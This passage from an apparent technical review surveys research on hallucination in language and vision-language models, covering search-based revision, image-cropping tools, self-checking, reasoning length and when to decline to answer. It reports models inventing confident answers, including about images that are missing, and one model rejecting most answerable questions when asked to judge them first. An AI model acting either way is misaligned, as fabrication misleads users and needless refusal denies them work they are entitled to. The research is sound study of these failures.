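Dates matter because a page that was accurate when written can be wrong by the time a model uses it. In FreshPrompt, sorting bare snippets by date gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% in random order. Adding the sources, dates and other details raised it only to 75.6%. Huang describes a similarly small effect in Astute RAG, a 2025 system that labels which passages came from a search and which the model generated. Labeling raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. The labels let a person trace a claim to its source, but they don't ensure that the model uses the right source.

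Newer models seem to make better use of search, judging by the 20-point rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on the FACTS Leaderboard's search test.

### Revising a draft with search results

A system can also search after the model has written an answer. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, did this in five steps:

1. A language model writes questions that cover each point in the draft. For a draft claiming that a sleeper's nostrils take turns every 45 minutes, one question is how often nostrils switch.
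2. The system searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage of up to four sentences.
3. The language model compares the answer implied by the draft with the one in the passage, which in this case is about two hours.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft as lightly as it can, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours".
5. The system returns the revised text with up to five supporting passages.

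The RARR paper compares its method with EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, giving both the same drafts and retrieved evidence. Human judges decided whether the evidence fully supported each sentence and whether the edit kept the draft's original intent. The table shows results for 150 answers to factual questions.

| | EFEC | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences before editing | 35.4% | 35.4% |
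| Supported sentences after editing | 48.3% | 43.4% |
| Gain | 12.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Drafts that kept their original intent | 16.0% | 90.0% |

EFEC often improved its score by deleting material. A text can have fewer errors simply because it contains less information, as with captions that stop after the most obvious objects. One draft named the head of an Indian pay commission, correctly dated its creation to 2014 and wrongly dated its report to 2016. EFEC kept only the creation date. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest.

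RARR still left more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. It can also add errors. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR found a page advertising reruns on MeTV and changed the network. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

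The wording of a search also affects which evidence it finds. Luyu Gao and colleagues checked a draft sentence that claimed California produces the most peaches. When they used the sentence as the query, they found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina.

### Examining the picture again

Early systems for correcting image descriptions relied on specialised programs. *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models* (Chang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, Woodpecker, which Shukang Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Woodpecker extracts the main objects from a description, checks them with an object detector and a separate model that answers questions about images, and then uses a language model to rewrite the text. A program that reads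 text in images can check claims about signs and labels in the same way. These programs were trained differently from the model that wrote the description, so they may not share its biases, such as adding a fork beside every plate. However, a detector can check only the kinds of object it has learned to recognise.

More recent models can call image tools while they reason. OpenAI's o3 popularised the practice in 2025, and *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) lists many open models since trained to crop and zoom. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical tool. The model writes a request that names an image and gives the corners of a rectangle. Software cuts out that rectangle and adds it to the conversation as a new image, which the model can crop again.

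Zooming helps because resizing discards detail that the original file still contains. Suppose a photo of the Rio–Antirrio Bridge is 3,584 pixels wide and the model shrinks it to 896. A distant tower 40 pixels wide shrinks to 10, less than a fifth of the width of a square in Gemma 3's grid. If the model instead crops a region 896 pixels wide, the tower stays 40 pixels wide and takes up about 70% of a square's width. If the original file is only 896 pixels wide, though, enlarging it adds no detail.

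The model also has to choose the right region. *LogT* (2026) counts a zoom as accurate if it includes at least 80% of the relevant area. Its model made at least one accurate zoom in 72% of the responses that needed one, a higher rate than the similarly trained models in the comparison.

### How much zooming adds

In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. For nearly every question, the relevant detail occupies at most 1% of the image. They tested nine models with and without a crop tool, and then with a tool that returned only black rectangles. The table shows results for three of the models.

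| Model | No tool | Crop tool | Black crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 12.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 8.3% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 1.6 |

For comparison, the majority answer of three people was correct on 63% of the questions. GPT-5.4 made three times as many crops as Gemini 3.1 Pro but improved less than half as much. Using tools corrected 129 of Gemini's answers but made 15 correct ones wrong. For GPT-5.4, it corrected 75 and made 20 wrong.

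These gains are unusually large because Jingru Chen and colleagues chose questions that require zooming. On V*, an older test of small details, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% with real crops and 84% with black ones. The black crops are also an imperfect control because they can mislead a model. On another older test, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% with black crops but 47.5% with no image.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, used a subtler replacement, returning a crop of the same size from the wrong part of the picture. The table shows accuracy on V* for four of their six open models.

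| Model | No tool | Real crops | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes gained nothing from its tool, and wrong crops didn't lower its score. Thyme improved by three points with real crops and by two with wrong ones, so most of its gain didn't depend on what the crops showed. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B evidently did use the crops, but the collapse in their scores with wrong crops exaggerates how much. They often detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting others, and Mini-o3 reached its tool-call limit in 85% of cases. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

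Zhiheng Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of each crop on multiple-choice questions. They defined the model's lead, g, as the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option, and compared the lead after a real crop with the lead after a wrong one:

visual evidence gain = g(after real crop) − g(after wrong crop)

For DeepEyes, a real crop raised the lead by 0.41 on average and a wrong crop raised it by 0.36. Most of the added confidence therefore came from requesting a crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised the lead by 0.20 and a wrong crop by almost zero, so the content of the crop mattered. However, the model made 64% of its requests when its lead was already above 0.95, and those crops added almost nothing.

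Training may explain some of the improvement that developers attribute to zooming. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), models that learned to request crops but never received them did as well as or better than models trained and tested with real crops. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) notes that training DeepEyes to reason in text alone had already improved it substantially. A fair test of an image tool therefore runs the same trained model with real crops, with wrong crops and without the tool, on questions that need fine detail.

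### One description, checked claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about a clear photo of the Rio–Antirrio Bridge:

"The Rio–Antirrio Bridge crosses a strait in Greece on three towers. It opened in 1998, six years before the Athens Olympics. A ferry is passing under the deck, and a road sign gives the distance to Patras as 3 km. There are no cars on the bridge because high winds have closed it."

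The table shows how a checker with a search engine and image tools could test each claim. The photo and its details are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the Rio–Antirrio Bridge | Both | Compare the photo with captioned pictures found online | True |
| It crosses a strait in Greece | Search | Look up the bridge | True |
| The photo shows three towers | Image | Enlarge both ends of the bridge and count | False, it shows four |
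| The bridge opened in 1998 | Search | Find a reliable account of the opening | False, it opened in 2004 |
| It opened six years before the Athens Olympics | Search | Compare the corrected year with the year of the games | False, both were in 2004 |
| A ferry is under the deck | Image | Enlarge the water and run an object detector | False, the water is empty |
| The sign gives the distance as 3 km | Image | Enlarge the sign and run a text reader | False, it gives 8 km |
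| There are no cars on the bridge | Image | Enlarge the deck | True |
| High winds have closed the bridge | Both | Find the photo's date, then search for a closure that day | Unknown, the photo has no date |

The checker has to identify the bridge first, because the searches depend on its name. It also has to recheck the comparison with the Olympics after correcting the opening year, or it will repeat RARR's mistake with Homer Simpson's fingers.

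The ferry shows why the checker needs to match each claim with the right kind of evidence. A search would reveal that ferries do cross this strait, which is true but irrelevant to what was on the water when someone took the photo. A search about the towers is more useful, because learning that the bridge has four gives the checker a reason to look again. It still can't settle the count, since one tower might be outside the frame. (If the retrieved text contradicts a clear photo, the system also needs a conflict policy.)

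The corrected description could read, "The Rio–Antirrio Bridge crosses a strait in Greece on four towers. It opened in 2004, the year of the Athens Olympics. A road sign gives the distance to Patras as 8 km, and there are no cars on the bridge." It omits the ferry because the photo contradicts it, and the closure because nothing supports it.

### When the writer checks its own work

Searches and image tools take time and money, so developers have also tried making models check their own answers. In Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them separately, and revises the draft. Answering separately keeps the draft's wording from influencing the second set of answers. But as Huang notes, both sets come from the same memory. A model that has learned 1998 as the bridge's opening year will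 probably give that year again.

Chang and colleagues built a similar system for images, called Dentist. ChatGPT breaks a description into short questions, the vision-language model that wrote the description answers them, and ChatGPT uses the answers to correct the text. The process repeats until the text's meaning stops changing. If the meaning is still changing after a set number of rounds, the system keeps the first correction.

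Dentist improved accuracy by 10% to 16% for three early models on one question category, image quality. A self-check can therefore be useful, especially when a model invents an object late in a long description but would answer correctly if asked about it directly. It can do little about a detail lost in encoding. The same encoder normally produces the same visual tokens from the same photo at the same size, so a tower missing from the first set will also be missing from the second.

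An independent checker can catch many more errors than one that shares the writer's memory or encoder and therefore repeats its mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 claims in a draft are wrong. An independent checker that misses a fifth of these errors leaves 4, while one that repeats four-fifths of them leaves 16. Huang also cites tests in which models that retried reasoning problems without outside feedback sometimes introduced new errors. Developers should therefore count the correct answers that a check spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

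A crop provides somewhat more independent evidence than a second look at the whole photo, because the encoder receives detail that resizing had removed. A different vision model also helps if it makes different mistakes, although it sees only the same photo. A search can find evidence from outside the photo, such as a record made by someone who was there when the bridge opened.

### Whether longer reasoning improves recall

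Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This adds no outside evidence, and it's not obvious why it should help with a simple factual question.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering closed-book questions. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce wrong answers. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrong answers on one test rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning became more than eight times as long. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer the question when it reasoned for less time.

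Reasoning sometimes led the model to accept its own guess. Asked when a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b first suggested "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and wrote that it was "fairly sure", but the year was wrong. However, longer reasoning reduced errors in two models, mostly because they declined to answer more questions.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little improvement on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Without outside sources, everything the model writes depends on its weights and the prompt. If A is the correct answer, θ the weights, Y the text the model writes and I the amount of information one gives about another, then for a given prompt:

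I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; θ)

Reasoning can help a model use information that a direct answer would miss, though it can't create information that the weights lack. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found this benefit in *Thinking to Recall* when they compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the chance that a single answer was correct, and often raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers was correct by even more. The second measure shows what a model can reach, though a user normally gets only one answer.

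Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. Real reasoning did better, largely because it contained related facts. Supplying a short list of those facts, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the gain even with reasoning switched off.

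For example, a model might fail to recall the bridge's opening year directly but remember that it opened just before the Athens Olympics, which were in 2004. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could help: the related fact might prompt the model to recall a year it has stored, or let it work out a year it hasn't. An invented fact can also mislead the model. If it recalls that construction began in 1998 but invents a two-year building period, it will conclude that the bridge opened in 2000. Gekhman and colleagues checked the intermediate facts with a search engine and found that final answers were substantially more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained a false fact.

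The two sets of results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter with longer reasoning, and they acknowledge that some reasoning can be better than none. The repeated "Let me think." also stopped helping beyond a certain length.

### Whether long reasoning loses sight of the image

When answering questions about images, a model may rely more on its own text as that text grows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception tests. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people where there were four, while the original model counted correctly. The reasoning models also gave less attention to visual tokens, and this attention fell further as their reasoning grew longer.

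This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the reasoning models had also received extra training. Chengzhi Liu and colleagues therefore varied reasoning length within individual models, using activation steering and other methods. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. It peaked at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on maths problems, but for both, empty reasoning was worse than the normal amount.

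Falling attention to the image is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem, because the image's share shrinks automatically as text accumulates. A model that attended equally to every token would give the image 85% of its attention when the context held 256 visual tokens and 44 text tokens, but only 20% after another 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether models still need the image later in their reasoning. In eight models, attention to visual tokens peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined. Deleting all the visual tokens partway through the reasoning removed up to 59% of the tokens in the prompt, with only a very small loss of accuracy.

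A model can therefore extract what it needs from the image early and then rely on the text it has written. Once it has written "four towers", it can use that number without the photo, but if it miscounted, it may keep using the wrong number without checking the photo again. The experiment shows that removing the image late usually does little harm on these benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from looking again.

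Other researchers have looked for more specific causes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) note that attention to the image also fades in models that don't reason at length. They found that reasoning models invent things mainly in associative steps, such as going from a bridge to a strait to a ferry. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) describes a sharp drop in attention to the image at turning points where the model is uncertain, just before it starts to hallucinate. According to *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026), prompts such as "think step by step" also scatter attention across the image, away from the relevant region.

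These findings suggest that the timing of a second look at the image matters more than keeping attention on it throughout generation. Before mentioning a ferry, for example, a model could zoom in on the water, which would put new visual tokens next to the sentence it is writing.

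## Deciding when to decline to answer

A model may still be unable to answer a question after searching for sources or looking more closely at an image. For example, there may be no record of when a minor road bridge opened, or fog may hide some of its towers in the user's only photo. The model can then guess or decline. Declining avoids a false claim but gives up the chance of a correct answer, so the best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm an error would do.

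### Why rare facts produce errors

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucination to pretraining and to how developers grade models. The *Nature* article revises the paper OpenAI released in September 2025.

The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. A simple program labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a set probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the program's error rate puts a lower limit on the model's own error rate when it writes:

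writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's total probability for the statements above the cut-off differs from their real share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. V/E is also small for a stranger's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the birthday never appeared in training, the program can only sort by chance, so it is wrong half the time. The limit is then close to 2 × ½, or 100%, which is consistent with a guess being right about once in 365 tries.

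Developers can't count the facts missing from the training text, but they can estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower this minimum for a perfectly calibrated model to about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

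The theorem gives no useful limit for national capitals, which appear many times and are rarely a source of model errors. But models have often invented references, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a network is a poor substitute for a database.

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable either. OpenAI gives the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most questions.

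### When a guess is worth the risk

Later training could teach a model to decline, but most tests, like a right-or-wrong reward, favour guessing because declining scores no better than a wrong answer. The 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale on which "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Search doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still has a better expected score than declining when the search finds nothing.

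The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

As with the penalties Che and colleagues analysed, answering is better than declining only when p is greater than t. The table applies this rule to a model that is 60% sure a bridge opened in 2004, assuming its confidence is accurate.

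| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, an error corrected in the 2026 version. Giving t points for declining and none for a wrong answer leads to the same choices, and Kalai and colleagues used this scoring rule in their prompts because it is easier to understand.

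One study tested four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. It also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. The net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated | Net score, rule stated, with check |
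|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule raised all four net scores even without the check, but the models still answered too often. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

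Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves accuracy when the model is told that errors carry no penalty. In that condition, however, the model never declines and picks the better of its two answers, so the improvement doesn't show that a model can decline more often without losing accuracy.

The proposal has practical limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Users rarely state a threshold, and a system that gives medical advice needs a different one from a system that expands acronyms. Classifying answers only as correct, wrong or declined also leaves out hedged answers such as "probably 2004".

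The experiment doesn't show that benchmark scores caused the guessing. TruthRL provides more direct evidence that grading can cause guessing, since the model stopped declining to answer altogether when it was trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

### Answering less and knowing more

A model that declines more often will usually make fewer errors, even if it knows nothing more. To distinguish declining more often from knowing more, evaluators report coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and selective error (the share of those answers that are wrong). The table shows both, calculated from Kalai and colleagues' results on SimpleQA.

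| Model and prompt | Coverage | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 97.4% | 20.6% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 36.8% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 98.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini when each received only the question. But when prompted to guess, it got almost the same results as o4-mini, so it evidently had little more knowledge. Its advantage was in selecting which questions to answer. Its selective error, the share of its answers that were wrong, fell from about 78% to a still high 56.5%, whereas declining at random would have left it near 78%. The extra guesses it made when prompted were right only about 9% of the time, so most of its refusals were sensible.

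Selective error can also rise when models decline more often. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each one was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, so their coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, from 38.5% to 34.5%, but selective error, their share of the questions answered, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

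Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge to warn users, and only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. The results fit Kalai and colleagues' account but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't vary how the models were trained or graded.

The study also shows how easily a test can penalise the right behaviour. Two people whose scores agreed closely had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers had to relabel 247 replies before the analysis.

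### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

To decline at the right time, a text-only model answering a closed-book question has to estimate whether it learned the fact. A familiar name in the question is not enough evidence that it did.

A vision-language model has to estimate whether the image contains the evidence needed to answer. If the question is about a bridge, for example, the user may have attached no photo, or a photo of a different bridge. Part of the bridge may be outside the frame or behind a ship, and a sign may be too blurred to read. Even when a person could answer from the photo, the model may be unable to because resizing or encoding removed the detail it needs.

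In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) labeled 926 unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs by what was missing. A question could have more than one label.

| Reason the photo can't settle the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The relevant part is too small or lacks detail | 52.4% |
| Something hides it, or it isn't visible | 44.3% |
| It extends outside the frame | 11.5% |
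| The text is unreadable | 11.1% |
| The thing isn't in the scene | 9.5% |
| The answer needs outside information | 1.7% |

Most of these questions are about things that are in the image, so a model can't pass just by recognising that an object is absent. A text-only model faces a similar task when the user supplies a document, because it has to judge whether the document contains the answer.

### Signals that an answer is weak

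The simplest signal is agreement among repeated answers to the same question. Comparing the words alone would count "2004" and "It opened in 2004" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. In He and Chen's version, the model gives ten answers, and a second model puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. If six answers give 2004, three give 2003 and one gives 1998, the entropy is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. It would be 2.30 if all ten years were different and zero if they were all the same.

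Zero disagreement between samples shows only that the model is consistent. As Huang notes, every sample can repeat the same memorised error, and with images, the language prior can also produce the same error in every sample.

Another approach is to alter the photo, for example by blurring it, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have been using the photo. But this tests whether the answer depends on what the blur removes, not whether the photo supports it. A large bridge with four towers may still be recognisable when blurred, so a sound answer can stay the same. A model that misreads a small sign may change its answer when the sign gets blurrier, even though the original answer was wrong.

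Probes look for a signal in a model's internal activations. He and Chen found that the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, with an AUC of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. This held even when the prompt didn't mention that a question might be unanswerable.

They compared several signals on their own test, VAD-R, and on TUBench and UNK-VQA. TUBench includes questions about code, geometry and tables, and UNK-VQA uses altered photos and questions. The table shows how often each method correctly classified questions as answerable or unanswerable. The first row is calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

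| Method | VAD-R | TUBench | UNK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time (the more common one) | 50.0% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 69.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Drop in the answer's probability when noise covers the photo | 50.3% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Disagreement after rewording the question and altering the photo | 58.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Classifier trained on the model's scores for its first word | 80.7% | 50.3% | 54.5% |
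| Rep2Act (explained below) | 87.3% | 54.2% | 55.4% |

The two trained methods did best on VAD-R, which supplied training examples for Rep2Act. On the other tests, neither did much better than giving the same verdict every time. A probe may have learned what unanswerable questions look like in one dataset rather than a general sign that evidence is missing.

A developer also has to decide how strong a signal must be before the model declines. Huang describes conformal abstention, which sets the cut-off using example questions with known answers, so that errors stay below a chosen rate. The guarantee depends on new questions resembling those examples.

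Another method in Huang's review builds the choice into decoding. It mixes three sets of scores for the next word, one from memory (m), one from the supplied document (d) and one from a prompt to decline (a):

z = wₘ × zₘ + w_d × z_d + (1 − wₘ − w_d) × zₐ

When the model has little confidence in either its memory or the document, it puts most of the weight on declining to answer. But the weights reflect only the model's confidence, so a clearly written but wrong document can still determine the answer.

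### Tests with unanswerable visual questions

A fair test has to penalise both false answers and needless refusals. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies ways to steer models towards declining, describes a benchmark called MM-UPD that does this by pairing questions. One question in each pair can be answered. The other can't, because the correct option is missing, the options are irrelevant or the question doesn't fit the image. A model gets credit for dual accuracy only if it answers the first and declines the second, so a model that always declines scores zero.

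Even with pairing, a model can still use clues in the wording. He and Chen trained a classifier on the questions and options from MM-UPD, without the images, and it identified the unanswerable ones 90% of the time. For VAD-R, they removed questions that a text-only classifier could sort easily. They also left out any "unanswerable" option, since offering one reminds the model that it can decline.

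The test has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. He and Chen first asked each question directly, then asked the model to judge whether the photo contained enough evidence to answer it. The table shows results for four of the 11 models.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, asked directly | Unanswerable questions identified, asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted, asked to judge |
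|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

All four models answered most of the unanswerable questions when asked them directly, although they could identify these questions when asked to judge whether they were answerable. The gap was largest for counting questions. GPT-5.4 mini declined fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones when asked directly, but identified all of them when asked to judge.

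Asking a model to judge whether a question is answerable before it responds is a simple safeguard, but it can lead the model to reject many answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified almost every unanswerable question but also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.8 avoided most false answers without rejecting as many answerable questions.

Some of the gap may come from the direct prompt, which asked for a concise response and left little room to explain what was missing. The labels also contain errors. A language model wrote the questions, another checked the unanswerable ones, and a manual check of 100 examples found 93% of the annotations accurate. The three closed models are smaller, cheaper versions, so the strongest models may behave differently.

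He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act, trains a model to begin its response with a one-letter decision to answer or decline. Further training makes the explanation follow from that decision. After this training, a 3-billion-parameter model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions on VAD-R and answered 86.7% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on three ordinary visual tests fell by less than half a point.

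The evidence that this generalises is weak. He and Chen highlight an average F1 of 53.3% on TUBench, just above GPT-4o's 52.2%. But their F1 score treats "unanswerable" as the positive class, so a program that declined every question would score about 65%. A correct refusal can also come with a wrong reason. When He and Chen used the first-word classifier to make the 3-billion-parameter model decline, it chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its responses were also correct in content.

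### When the image is missing altogether

The clearest reason to decline a visual question is that the image is missing. For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested models on questions from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the images removed. The older o3 model still gave confident answers about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The improvement didn't carry over to every prompt. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the later GPT-5.2 was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced the change to prompts with strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer. A model can't meet such a requirement and also say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the format.

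The 9% for GPT-5 is also much lower than the rates of over 60% in the Mirage study, which used different questions and newer versions of the model. A low rate on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another. Developers who need a number in a fixed format can add a code for "no image" or "not visible" so the model can decline without breaking the format. They can also have ordinary software check for an attachment before the model runs, but this check won't catch a photo of the wrong bridge.

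## Answers that need both the image and world knowledge

Suppose a user uploads a photo of the Rio–Antirrio Bridge and asks, "When was this bridge opened?" The model has to recognise the bridge and then recall or look up the year. It can fail at either step. It can also fail to connect the two, giving the wrong year even though it recognises the bridge and would answer "2004" if the question named it.

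### The same fact, named or shown

Researchers measure this last failure by asking for the same fact twice, once naming the entity and once showing a picture of it instead. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* that accuracy dropped by as much as 18% in some models when a picture replaced the name.

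Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a much larger gap in seven early models, including GPT-4V. They kept a question only if the model could identify the thing in the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and couldn't guess the answer from a meaningless image. The models answered 84.7% of these questions correctly with only the name, but 42.1% with only the picture. They also got almost every sum right when it was typed as "5 + 17", but only 31% when one number was handwritten and the question called it "the digit in the image". The method probably exaggerates the gap, because it selects questions that the model has already answered correctly with the name in the text.

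Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with the text models they were built from. Where no separate text model existed, they compared the model's answers from pictures with its own answers from text. The text model received the name of each question's subject, and the vision-language model received a picture of it. They discarded pictures that the vision-language model misidentified, until each pair had answered 1,000 questions. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, accuracy was lower with pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, with and without a prompt to reason first.

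| Model | Named | Shown | Named, with reasoning | Shown, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The gap is large in the LLaVA models, which had relatively little training on images, and small or absent in the others. Reasoning helps most models more when they are given a picture than when they are given a name, because once a model has written "This is the Rio–Antirrio Bridge", the second step is an ordinary text question. Reasoning doesn't reliably help weak models, though, and LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 19% to 18% with it.

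### Recognising the bridge too late

When a text model processes the name of a bridge, its early layers add stored facts about the bridge, such as the year it was built, to the name's vectors. Later layers then pick out the fact the question needs. With a photo, the model has no name to start from. If it recognises the bridge only in its middle layers, the vectors have already passed the early layers that would have added the year.

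Venhoff and colleagues looked for this delay in three LLaVA models. They added noise to the name or the picture and measured which layers affected the answer. The early layers mattered when the text models were given a name, but not when the LLaVA models were given a picture. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, they mattered for both names and pictures. They also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The probes did poorly in the LLaVA models until the middle-to-late layers, but did well throughout Gemma and Qwen.

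The researchers then copied the text model's early-layer outputs into each LLaVA model, using questions that only the text model had answered correctly. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The result shows that the missing outputs matter, but it doesn't prove that lateness caused the loss, because the copied outputs may already contain the fact. Back-patching tests this more directly by copying a model's own later vectors into its earlier layers, so that those layers can use what the model has already recognised. It recovered only 13%.

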